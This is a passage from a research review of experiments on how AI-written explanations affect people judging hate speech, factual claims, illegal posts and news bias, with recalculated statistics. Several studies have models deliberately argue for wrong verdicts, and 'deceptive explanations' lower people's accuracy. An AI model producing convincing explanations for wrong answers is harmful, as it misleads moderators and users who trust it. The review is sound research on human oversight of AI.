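The table shows the average ratings, with the change from ratings of the tweet alone in brackets. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the dataset's label. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much more hateful people rated the hateful tweets than the harmless ones.

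| Shown with the tweet | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Direct argument, right verdict | 2.73 (−0.43) | 3.94 (−0.02) | 1.21 |
| Direct argument, wrong verdict | 3.64 (+0.48) | 3.57 (−0.39) | −0.07 |
| Step-by-step argument, right verdict | 2.69 (−0.47) | 4.39 (+0.43) | 1.70 |
| Step-by-step argument, wrong verdict | 3.25 (+0.09) | 3.81 (−0.15) | 0.56 |
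| Both direct arguments | 3.14 (−0.02) | 3.97 (+0.01) | 0.83 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 (−0.03) | 4.11 (+0.15) | 0.98 |
| Background note | 2.82 (−0.34) | 4.05 (+0.09) | 1.23 |

The changes of 0.39 or more in the rows for one-sided arguments are all statistically significant at the 1% level. The drop for harmless tweets with a background note is significant at the 5% level. (The paper prints the two changes in that row as −0.24 and +0.11, which don't match its own averages.)

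Direct arguments for the wrong verdict misled readers the most. People who read them rated the harmless tweets slightly more hateful than the hateful ones, so on average they could no longer tell the two groups apart.

It is harder to say how many decisions this would change. A rise of 0.48 could mean that about half the readers went up by one point, which might leave most of their verdicts unchanged, or that one reader in eight went from 1 to 5.

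The harmless tweets were also ambiguous. Without an explanation, people rated them 3.16 on average, just above the middle of the scale. Some contained slurs that the dataset's annotators had excused because of the context. An argument that such a tweet was hateful pushed people in a direction many were already leaning, and it would probably have had less effect on a clearly harmless tweet.

Step-by-step arguments persuaded people mainly when they were right. Those for the wrong verdict moved ratings by only 0.09 points on harmless tweets and 0.15 on hateful ones, and neither effect is significant. The direct prompt's wrong arguments had a much larger effect on harmless tweets, at 0.48 points. The difference between the two prompts on hateful tweets is smaller and could be due to chance.

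Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to build convoluted cases for wrong verdicts when it argued in steps, and that readers found these cases unsound. But readers' ratings of each argument's soundness, on a scale of 1 to 5, don't fit this account. For harmless tweets, they rated wrong step-by-step and wrong direct arguments about the same (3.47 and 3.49). For hateful tweets, they rated the wrong step-by-step arguments as sounder than the wrong direct ones (2.88 against 2.35), yet the step-by-step arguments swayed them less. Perhaps some people didn't read the longer step-by-step arguments closely.

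As in the BiasX survey, people's ratings of the explanations did not reliably show which ones were correct. On harmless tweets, people rated the direct arguments for "hateful" as sounder than the correct arguments for "not hateful" (3.49 against 3.14).

### What "misclassified" counts

The researchers converted ratings to verdicts by treating a score of 1 or 2 as "not hateful" and a score of 4 or 5 as "hateful". They then compared the majority verdict of the three people who saw each version of a tweet with the majority verdict from the first round, and counted the tweet as misclassified if the two differed.

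The judgments of three crowdworkers who had seen no explanation were therefore treated as correct. If those three were wrong and an explanation led the next three to the right answer, that answer also counted as a misclassification.

Different people judged the tweet in each round, so some majorities would have changed even if nobody had read the explanations. How many depends on how divided people are. Suppose that a share *p* of all crowdworkers would give the more popular verdict on a tweet. The chance that a panel of three reaches that verdict is

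m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and the chance that two separate panels disagree is 2m(1 − m).

| Share of people giving the more popular verdict | Chance that a panel of three reaches it | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 46% |
| 67% | 74% | 38% |
| 80% | 90% | 19% |
| 90% | 97% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

If crowdworkers were split in the same way as the original annotators, two panels would disagree on 38% of the 50 tweets with a two-to-one split and on none of the others. The panels would therefore disagree on about 19 tweets in 100, almost exactly the reported 20%, even if the explanations persuaded no one. The calculation is rough, because three annotators are too few to measure how divided people are and a rating of 3 counted for neither side. But it shows that the 20% can't be read as the share of tweets on which GPT-3 changed people's minds.

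The study's results also support this. When people saw both direct arguments, average ratings changed by no more than 0.02 points, yet Wang and colleagues still counted a significant number of misclassified tweets. Ordinary disagreement would produce this pattern, with verdicts changing in both directions and the average staying about the same. The paired arguments may also have persuaded some people in each direction.

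The direction of the changes is better evidence of persuasion. Direct arguments for "hateful" led more panels to call harmless tweets hateful, and arguments for "not hateful" had the opposite effect. Together with the average ratings, this leaves little doubt that one-sided arguments influenced people. To find out how many verdicts the arguments changed, the researchers could have shown the tweets without explanations to another 300 people and subtracted the disagreement between the two unaided groups.

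### People who disagree with themselves

Asking the same people twice would not have removed the problem entirely. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same material two weeks apart, with no new information in between. The crowdworkers gave the same answer about whether a text was offensive only 74.4% of the time, which is only a little more often than two different people agreed (68.3%).

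These figures probably overstate the instability in an ordinary queue, since the researchers picked 50 texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the study finished it, and some of the inconsistency may be due to carelessness. However, an earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found a similar rate of self-agreement.

Taking the majority answer of a three-person panel doesn't remove this much inconsistency. If each member independently changed about one answer in four, the majority would reverse on 16% of the tweets where the panel was first unanimous and 35% of those where it was split. A study of explanations that asks people to judge the same posts again after two weeks would therefore need a group that sees no explanation either time. Answers drift less when people are asked again within minutes, but people may then repeat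 their first answer to be consistent.

### Persuasive power is not an error rate

Because GPT-3 did not choose which verdict to argue for, its arguments were wrong half the time, regardless of how well it could recognise hate speech. The results therefore show how much a wrong argument can change people's judgments, but not how often a working model would produce one.

A larger experiment shows that the effect of AI arguments on people's accuracy depends on how often those arguments are wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Accuracy was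 70.2% for people who worked alone, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

Wrong arguments lowered people's accuracy slightly more than right ones raised it. But if a model argued for the wrong answer on only 10% of questions, overall accuracy would be about 80%, well above what people managed alone. The model would begin to lower overall accuracy at an error rate of about 45%. Both estimates assume that people trust the model equally however often it has been wrong, and that its mistakes aren't concentrated on questions that people also find hard.

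Arguments for an assigned verdict may differ from the explanations a model gives for its own mistakes. A model may argue badly for an absurd verdict it has been assigned, but its own errors usually happen because the post looks hateful or harmless at first sight. Its explanation might then be more convincing than any in Wang and colleagues' experiment. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that chooses its own verdicts on hate speech in English, French and Greek. The 18 annotators who rated its explanations gave lower marks for content when the verdict was wrong, though they still found the writing acceptably fluent. So people can spot some of a model's own errors, at least when their task is to rate the explanation. These annotators had also helped create the test set, so they may have known the texts better than a moderator seeing a post for the first time.

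Giving a model a wrong verdict to explain may do more to mislead a judge than telling the model to be persuasive. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models judged whether proposed answers were correct. They rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain explanation, and 12.5 points less often when the explanation was deliberately persuasive. Whether people respond the same way is an open question.

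### The verdict or the reasons?

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with a bare verdict, which Wang and colleagues and the BiasX researchers did not do. In their study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, about 590 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from GPT-3, and could then change their rating. Half the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason.

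Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong labels lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the label accounts for roughly 70% of the total effect. Much of the shift in Wang and colleagues' ratings could likewise come from the verdict, though probably a smaller share than for headlines, because people can judge a tweet's words themselves but usually can't check a headline on the spot.

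The claim in the paper's title that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones is less secure. It is based on how far people moved their ratings, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards "true" but three points towards "false". Deceptive explanations would therefore tend to produce bigger changes even if people found both kinds equally convincing.

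Knowing the subject did not clearly protect people from wrong explanations. If anything, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading one. This is weak evidence about professional moderators, whose knowledge comes from training and practice. Their accuracy did not fall measurably when Calabrese and colleagues showed them wrong tags.

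Moderators would also have time to learn that explanations can be wrong, unlike Wang and colleagues' participants, who saw one tweet each. In the quiz, the share of people who followed Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed its right ones did not fall significantly. But Claude was wrong half the time, so a moderator whose tool is wrong once in 20 posts would learn more slowly. People who confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong arguments also became less willing to follow its later advice, whether right or wrong.

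### Both arguments side by side

Wang and colleagues recommend showing moderators the arguments for both verdicts. Other researchers have tried this format, called a contrastive explanation, in fact-checking. Average ratings barely changed with either pair of arguments, and panels changed their verdicts least often with the step-by-step pair.

That makes the format safer than a one-sided argument, but not necessarily useful. The gap between hateful and harmless tweets was 0.83 points with the direct pair and 0.98 with the step-by-step pair, compared with 0.80 for people who saw only the tweet. Showing no explanation would avoid misleading moderators just as well and give them less to read.

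Two-sided arguments may help more when the reader can't see all the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people answered questions about a text with the help of quotations that AI models had selected. They chose the wrong answer in 22% of cases when one model argued for one answer, and in 12% when two models debated. A model arguing alone for the wrong answer could often leave out passages that contradicted its answer, and an opponent could supply them. A moderator judging a short post already has the whole text, so an opponent has less to add unless the verdict depends on something outside the post.

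The step-by-step pairs also averaged 173 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading that many words takes 43 seconds, more than twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on an entire decision. The direct pairs averaged 75 words, which take about 19 seconds.

People skipped some of that text even though they had no queue of posts to review. On phones, the longer pairs ran past the bottom of the screen, and 69 of the 300 people who received step-by-step pairs did not scroll to the end. The argument for "hateful" came first, so anyone who stopped early would have seen a one-sided explanation. Shuffling the order would at least keep early stopping from always favouring removal.

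When the researchers left out those 69 people, the number of misclassified tweets fell further. They take this as a sign that reading both arguments helps, but dropping ratings could lower the count by itself. If the 69 were spread evenly, only about 46 of the 100 tweets would have kept all three ratings, and when two remaining raters disagree, there is no majority to compare. People who scroll to the end may also be more careful in general.

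The background notes may deserve more attention than Wang and colleagues gave them. With these notes, ratings of hateful and harmless tweets differed by 1.23 points, the widest gap for any format that did not argue for a verdict. The notes averaged 28 words, which a moderator could read in about seven seconds. However, readers rated their quality lowest, and many only summarised the tweet. Wang and colleagues also counted them among the formats that misled people, because many panels switched from "hateful" to "not hateful", although the average rating of hateful tweets did not fall.

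## Checking facts with ChatGPT explanations or with search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately and quickly people judged whether factual claims were true when they had ChatGPT's explanations. This task is close to what moderators do when a platform's rules forbid misinformation. ChatGPT reached its own verdicts, unlike GPT-3 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. People were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations as with passages from Wikipedia, and more than twice as fast. But when ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation gave the right answer only 35% of the time.

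### Five ways to check a claim

The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, 16 for each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The instructions discouraged searching the web.

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia to fool other people. One true example is "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons". Si and colleagues used only claims that take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify.

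One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search model ranked as most relevant. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which included its verdict. The fourth saw a contrastive explanation, with an argument for each verdict. The fifth saw both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the single explanation.

ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims when it worked from the same ten passages, and on 59.5% without them. These figures don't measure whether the reasons it gave were correct.

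| Shown with the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Arguments for both verdicts | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The two approximate figures are calculated here from the next two columns. The paper shows the missing times only in charts.

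People checked each claim a minute and a half faster with explanations than with passages. The passages totaled about 1,900 words per claim, and the screen showed only the first in full until people clicked on the others. Reading them all would take nearly eight minutes, so most people must have skimmed or stopped early.

The one-point difference in accuracy between people who read explanations and people who read passages means little, because with 16 people per group the margin of error is about eight points either way. Comparing people with ChatGPT itself is more informative. Someone who accepted its verdict every time would have scored about 78%, slightly more than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves.

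### Why equal time is a bad sign

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations agreed with it 65% of the time. People without help got the same claims wrong 51% of the time, so some of the readers would have made the same mistake anyway. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the explanations misled at least 29% of those who would have been right on their own. The figure was similar, at 28%, for the BiasX post that GPT-3.5 wrongly presented as harmless.

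This estimate is rough. Each person saw only four or five wrong explanations, so the 35% comes from about 70 judgments. The paper describes the fall from 49% as significant, but dividing the gap by its standard error, which the printed averages and standard deviations imply, gives

t = (0.49 − 0.35) / √(0.24²/16 + 0.22²/16) ≈ 1.7

That is significant only on a one-sided test with no correction for multiple comparisons. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is better established (t ≈ 2.2).

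People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed and resolved the errors. A wrong explanation usually contains something that doesn't fit, such as a conclusion that its own facts contradict. Resolving the problem takes time, so careful readers should spend longer on wrong explanations.

These results don't prove that people read the explanations carelessly, because they may have read every one carefully and missed the errors. Those who saw only the explanation also had little to check it against. In 40.7% of the cases where they correctly overruled ChatGPT, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx.

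*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 308 people each got eight factual questions along with an AI's answers. With an explanation but no sources, people took 1.08 minutes when the AI's answer was right and 1.05 when it was wrong. With links to sources but no explanation, they took 1.24 minutes on right answers and 1.39 on wrong ones. Presumably some people found that the sources contradicted the answer and spent the extra time deciding which to believe.

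### What the second argument costs

Contrastive explanations reduced overreliance. On claims where the single explanation was wrong, they raised accuracy from 35% to 56%. But on claims where the single explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because people had to choose between two arguments instead of following one verdict.

Right explanations were far more common, so the losses outweighed the gains:

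0.78 × 14 points lost − 0.22 × 21 points gained ≈ 6 points lost overall

Given these effects, contrastive explanations would lead to higher average accuracy than single ones only if the single explanations were right less than 60% of the time. A platform might still prefer contrastive explanations if it cared more about accuracy when the model is wrong than about average accuracy. But passages helped people about as much when ChatGPT was wrong (54% accuracy) and reduced their accuracy less when it was right (79%).

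ChatGPT could also write a convincing argument for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third, citing Wikipedia, when arguing for it. A reader without the passages could not tell which argument was accurate.

People most often relied on which argument seemed stronger, doing so in 41.8% of the judgments the researchers analysed. In another 26.9%, both arguments supported the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had ignored the instruction to argue the other side. That helped readers, but they would not have this clue with a model that followed instructions more reliably.

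ChatGPT's contrastive explanations still made people more accurate than they were without help, whereas two-sided arguments about hateful tweets barely changed average ratings. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's explanations included facts from Wikipedia that readers didn't have.

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues did not reproduce this result. For the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident, they showed workers a full set of evidence and reasoning for each verdict. These workers did no better than unaided workers when the AI's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other format they tested.

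Shorter alternatives to explanations may work better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which people saw a model's two most likely answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

### Why adding the passages did not fix the explanations

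Showing passages alongside the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, although the passages should let people catch its errors. Accuracy on these claims was 43% with both, compared with 35% with the explanation alone. It was 54% with the passages alone, which is not significantly different from 43% either. People took 2.7 minutes per claim with both, so adding the passages also removed the time saving.

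Missing evidence is only part of the reason the passages failed to help, though a poor search would mislead both ChatGPT and the reader. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest, so in almost three quarters of the cases where it was wrong, the full evidence was among the passages. People either didn't find that evidence or didn't see how it was relevant to the claim.

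The study by Si and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that combining explanations with passages offers no benefit over passages alone. The combination had the highest overall accuracy of the five conditions, at about 77%, but it could plausibly be several points more or less accurate than passages alone.

### Explanations from newer models

Later studies used newer models and larger groups, and most again found that explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat of the comparison between passages and explanations. In it, 162 people checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong, because the researchers had told the model to produce plausible errors. One group had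 the full article, another had three passages from it, and the third had an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

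The paper plots the last row without giving numbers, but they follow from the two rows above. If people accept a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives acceptance − accuracy = 0.6*w* − 0.3. For explanations, the difference is 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6, which means people caught only about 40% of the errors.

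The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, so a platform that looked only at averages would choose the explanations for their speed and miss twice as many errors as with the full article. Irons and colleagues included some explanations that correctly argued that the answer was wrong, so those that defended a wrong answer probably misled people more often than the average suggests.

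As with news headlines, explanations can make a wrong verdict more harmful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers with neither explanation nor sources, and 82.8% of those with an explanation. Explanations raised agreement with right answers more, from 67.2% to 78.2%. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, although people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time.

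People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose hard questions, each of which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The researchers also told GPT-4o which answer to explain, so the study does not show how often it would be wrong on its own. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied on those less. In one, GPT-4o wrote that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half.

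The safest way to help people check facts seems to be to show them evidence without a verdict. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, quotations and search results raised workers' accuracy on low-confidence sentences from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led workers to rely on the AI too much. Bonuses for accurate work did not significantly raise accuracy, which suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of effort.

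### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is the main exception to this pattern. The study used real claims from professional fact-checking sites, with verdicts and explanations from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, half of them with wrong verdicts, and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. All of them could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

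People used 39.5% of wrong verdicts when an explanation defended the verdict, 35.5% with no explanation, and 32.1% with an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the first two groups made only about 276 judgments each on wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed an increase of up to about 12 percentage points.

All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence. Click rates for links were much lower in Kim and colleagues' study. But explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants without explanations, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict.

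Easy access to evidence may therefore protect people from bad explanations, but the study's design also made it easy to reject the AI. Participants could ask for more research without deciding whether the claim was true, which a moderator with a queue may not be able to do. In early trials, people who had to decide tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to the AI.

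### Honest and deceptive explanations of news

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is the final report of the experiment on news headlines. It adds some evidence that people can spot a bad argument. The researchers compared logically valid explanations, whose reasons would establish the verdict if true, with invalid ones, whose reasons would not. When GPT-3 defended a false headline, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower on the five-point scale if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid.

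That is about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation to a wrong label (0.32 points), so an illogical explanation probably adds little to the label's effect. But a valid explanation can rest on invented facts, which readers can't detect by checking the logic. For true headlines that GPT-3 called false, the explanation's validity made no significant difference. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly harder to mislead.

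Studies like this depend on the researchers having the facts right. An earlier version by Danry and colleagues also included trivia, with a sample item that labelled "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, the colour given in the supposedly deceptive explanation. The published results cover only the headlines.

### How a fact differs from a policy violation

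A moderator judging "immigrants are parasites" knows the rule and can see the whole post, but someone checking the claim about Neptune can't tell from the claim itself how many moons the planet has. People therefore probably depend more on explanations when they check facts. This difference may help explain why wrong tags did not measurably reduce accuracy at Snapchat, where moderators could compare each tag with the words it marked. Their training may also have protected them; none of the fact-checking experiments used professional moderators.

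Facts, such as the number of moons Neptune has, are also the same on every platform, while the rules differ. To apply a misinformation policy, a moderator has to decide both whether a claim is false and whether the rules forbid that kind of falsehood. An explanation could correctly show that a claim about Neptune is false and still wrongly recommend removing it.

Reading evidence takes time that moderators rarely have. People spent 2.53 minutes on a claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations, which is about eight times and more than three times as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a post. Professional fact-checkers can take hours or days over a single claim, according to *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023). A platform that wants moderators to check evidence would have to give them minutes per post or send factual claims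 to a separate team that has the time.

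## Newer language models as advisers: reporting illegal content and labelling news

Better models make fewer mistakes, but a platform also needs to know whether people notice the remaining ones. Many earlier studies used explanations written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Three experiments published in 2026 used newer models, and people still followed much of the wrong advice. In two of these experiments, people caught more errors with some kinds of help than with others, and the most effective help seems to have covered the alternatives as well as the model's own answer.

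None of the experiments used a model current in December 2026. The advice was also wrong 40% to 51% of the time, largely because of how the researchers chose the material. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong advice, but they can't be used to estimate how often today's models give it.

### Which law does the post break?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. On Facebook's German form, users must choose from 22 legal provisions or "something else". Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built a similar form and tested it on 450 people in Germany recruited through Prolific.

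Each person went through a feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. One illegal post called foreigners "parasites" who should be driven out, and the right answer was incitement to hatred. People chose a legal provision, marked the elements of the offence, gave evidence from the post and recommended an action, such as removal.

A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one highlighted provision with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Both kinds of advice were right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the for-and-against version was wrong, it still favoured the incorrect provision by giving it the stronger arguments.

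| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 s | 236 s |

The 28-point gap on wrong advice is large, with a plausible range of about 17 to 39 points. The 4.7-point gap on right advice is not statistically significant. If both estimates are correct, the two formats lead to the same overall accuracy when

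4.7 × share of advice that is right = 28 × share that is wrong

This happens when the advice is right about 86% of the time. Below that, the arguments for and against do better. The equivalent figure in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment was 60%, possibly because readers there had nothing to check the two arguments against, while people here could check them against the post.

Participants took about half a minute longer with the for-and-against arguments, but the evidence for this is borderline (p = .064 in the main analysis). The researchers compared times only for posts where the advice was correct.

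People did worse with a wrong suggestion than with wrong for-and-against arguments, but the paper does not give the accuracy of people who had no help, so we do not know how many would have chosen the wrong provision anyway. The for-and-against format both added opposing arguments and removed the highlighted answer. Removing the answer may account for much of the gain, since leaving out the verdict also helped in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

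### Plausible errors do the most damage

Sekwenz and colleagues planted three kinds of wrong advice. For a post that incited hatred, a near miss might be the law against inciting crime, an overbroad suggestion might be the law against insults, and an irrelevant one might be the law against forging data. The paper shows accuracy for each kind only in a chart, but its odds ratios allow a rough estimate:

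| Wrong advice | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 23% right | 76% right |
| Overbroad | 44% right | 78% right |
| Irrelevant | 75% right | 70% right |

With near misses, the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were 10.96 times as high for people who saw arguments for and against. With irrelevant advice, the statistical model multiplies that figure by 0.07, which gives about 0.8, or no advantage. The paper's text describes an advantage for all three kinds of error, but its model doesn't support this for irrelevant advice.

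This makes sense, because someone who sees a forgery provision suggested for a post about foreigners doesn't need help to notice the mistake. People have to compare a similar but wrong provision with the right one to reject it, and the for-and-against version showed both. A real model is probably more likely to confuse two similar provisions than two unrelated ones, so the average of 46% may understate the harm from single suggestions.

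Choosing the right law more often did not lead to better reports in other respects. Two trained raters scored the reasons people wrote, and the three groups did not differ significantly. According to the abstract, people given a single suggestion can write worse reasons than people with no help. But in the paper's tables, people with a single suggestion scored slightly higher than unaided people on all four measures.

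This experiment is the closest of the three to moderation, because choosing a legal provision is similar to what Meta's moderators do when they label a post with the rule it broke. But the researchers excluded people who reported any of the harmless posts, and the rest all broke some law, so the study can't show whether either kind of advice leads people to report lawful speech, the mistake that gets posts wrongly removed. People also took more than three minutes per report, about 11 times as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a post.

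A smaller experiment suggests the same. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
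|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be due to chance. People who said they already knew the answer to a problem were most accurate with no explanation. That group was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that trained moderators would benefit in the same way.

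### A second opinion on the news

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, studied how often people change their minds when they see a model's label and explanation. In August 2024, they asked 124 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each person judged three extracts without help, then judged each again after seeing a label and explanation from GPT-4o. Half the participants saw a one-sentence explanation and half saw three bullet points.

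GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 49% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People working alone matched them 47% of the time, and their overall score was the same after they saw GPT-4o's answers. They changed 51 of their 372 answers (14%), but the corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

| | GPT-4o matched the reference (184 judgments) | GPT-4o did not match (188 judgments) |
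|---|---|---|
| People who matched it before | 68% | 26% |
| People who matched it after | 76% | 18% |
| Changed to the reference label | 16 | 3 |
| Changed away from it | 1 | 18 |
| Changed between two other labels | 2 | 11 |

Of the 51 changes, 42 were to GPT-4o's label. In 48 cases, a person chose the reference label and then saw that GPT-4o had given a different one, and they changed their answer in 18 of these (38%). The earlier estimates for GPT-3.5's wrong explanations were just under 30%, but they came from comparing different groups of people, whereas here the same people answered before and after seeing GPT-4o's label.

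The 18 changes may not all have been mistakes. The reference label is the political leaning that AllSides, a website that rates media bias, assigns to the publisher. A neutral report from a left-leaning newspaper therefore counts as left. Two trained researchers who labelled the extracts did not always match the reference either, agreeing with it on 90% and 82% of them.

The longer explanations were more persuasive. People changed 20% of their answers after reading three bullet points and 7.5% after reading one sentence. Among those who first disagreed with GPT-4o, 42% switched to its label with the longer explanation and 15% with the shorter one. But the longer explanations did not bring people closer to the reference labels, since 14 answers moved towards those labels and 14 moved away.

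GPT-4o labelled the extracts separately for each format and gave different labels to eight of the 60, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of format. The difference between the formats remained when the researchers left those eight out.

People also became more confident, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, whether or not GPT-4o's answer matched the reference. A moderator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped. Some of the increase may come from reading the extract twice, which can't be ruled out because no group judged the extracts again without seeing GPT-4o's answer.

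Labelling news is less like moderation than reporting illegal posts is. The workers had only short definitions of left, centre and right, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Moderators have detailed guidelines, which should make them agree far more often. The workers also chose an answer before seeing GPT-4o's, while a moderator usually knows from the start that something has flagged the post. People may be harder to sway once they have chosen an answer, so moderators could follow a model's label more often than these workers did.

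### Where explanations helped people catch errors

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's explanation can help people catch its mistakes. "Calibrated reliance" means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The researchers gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answer to each question. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six of the ten.

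| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Accuracy | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the students given ChatGPT-5's explanations scored above 60%, the score someone would have got by accepting every answer. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. In most earlier experiments, explanations that made people follow more right answers also made them accept more wrong ones.

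The gain in accuracy is well established, but the evidence on corrections is weaker. The paper reports the same test result for both measures (H = 22.30), which is probably a copying error. Judging by the percentages, students corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers with explanations and 22 of 80 without, a difference of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15. All of those judgments concern the same four questions, so an explanation that revealed the right answer to just one of them could produce most of the difference.

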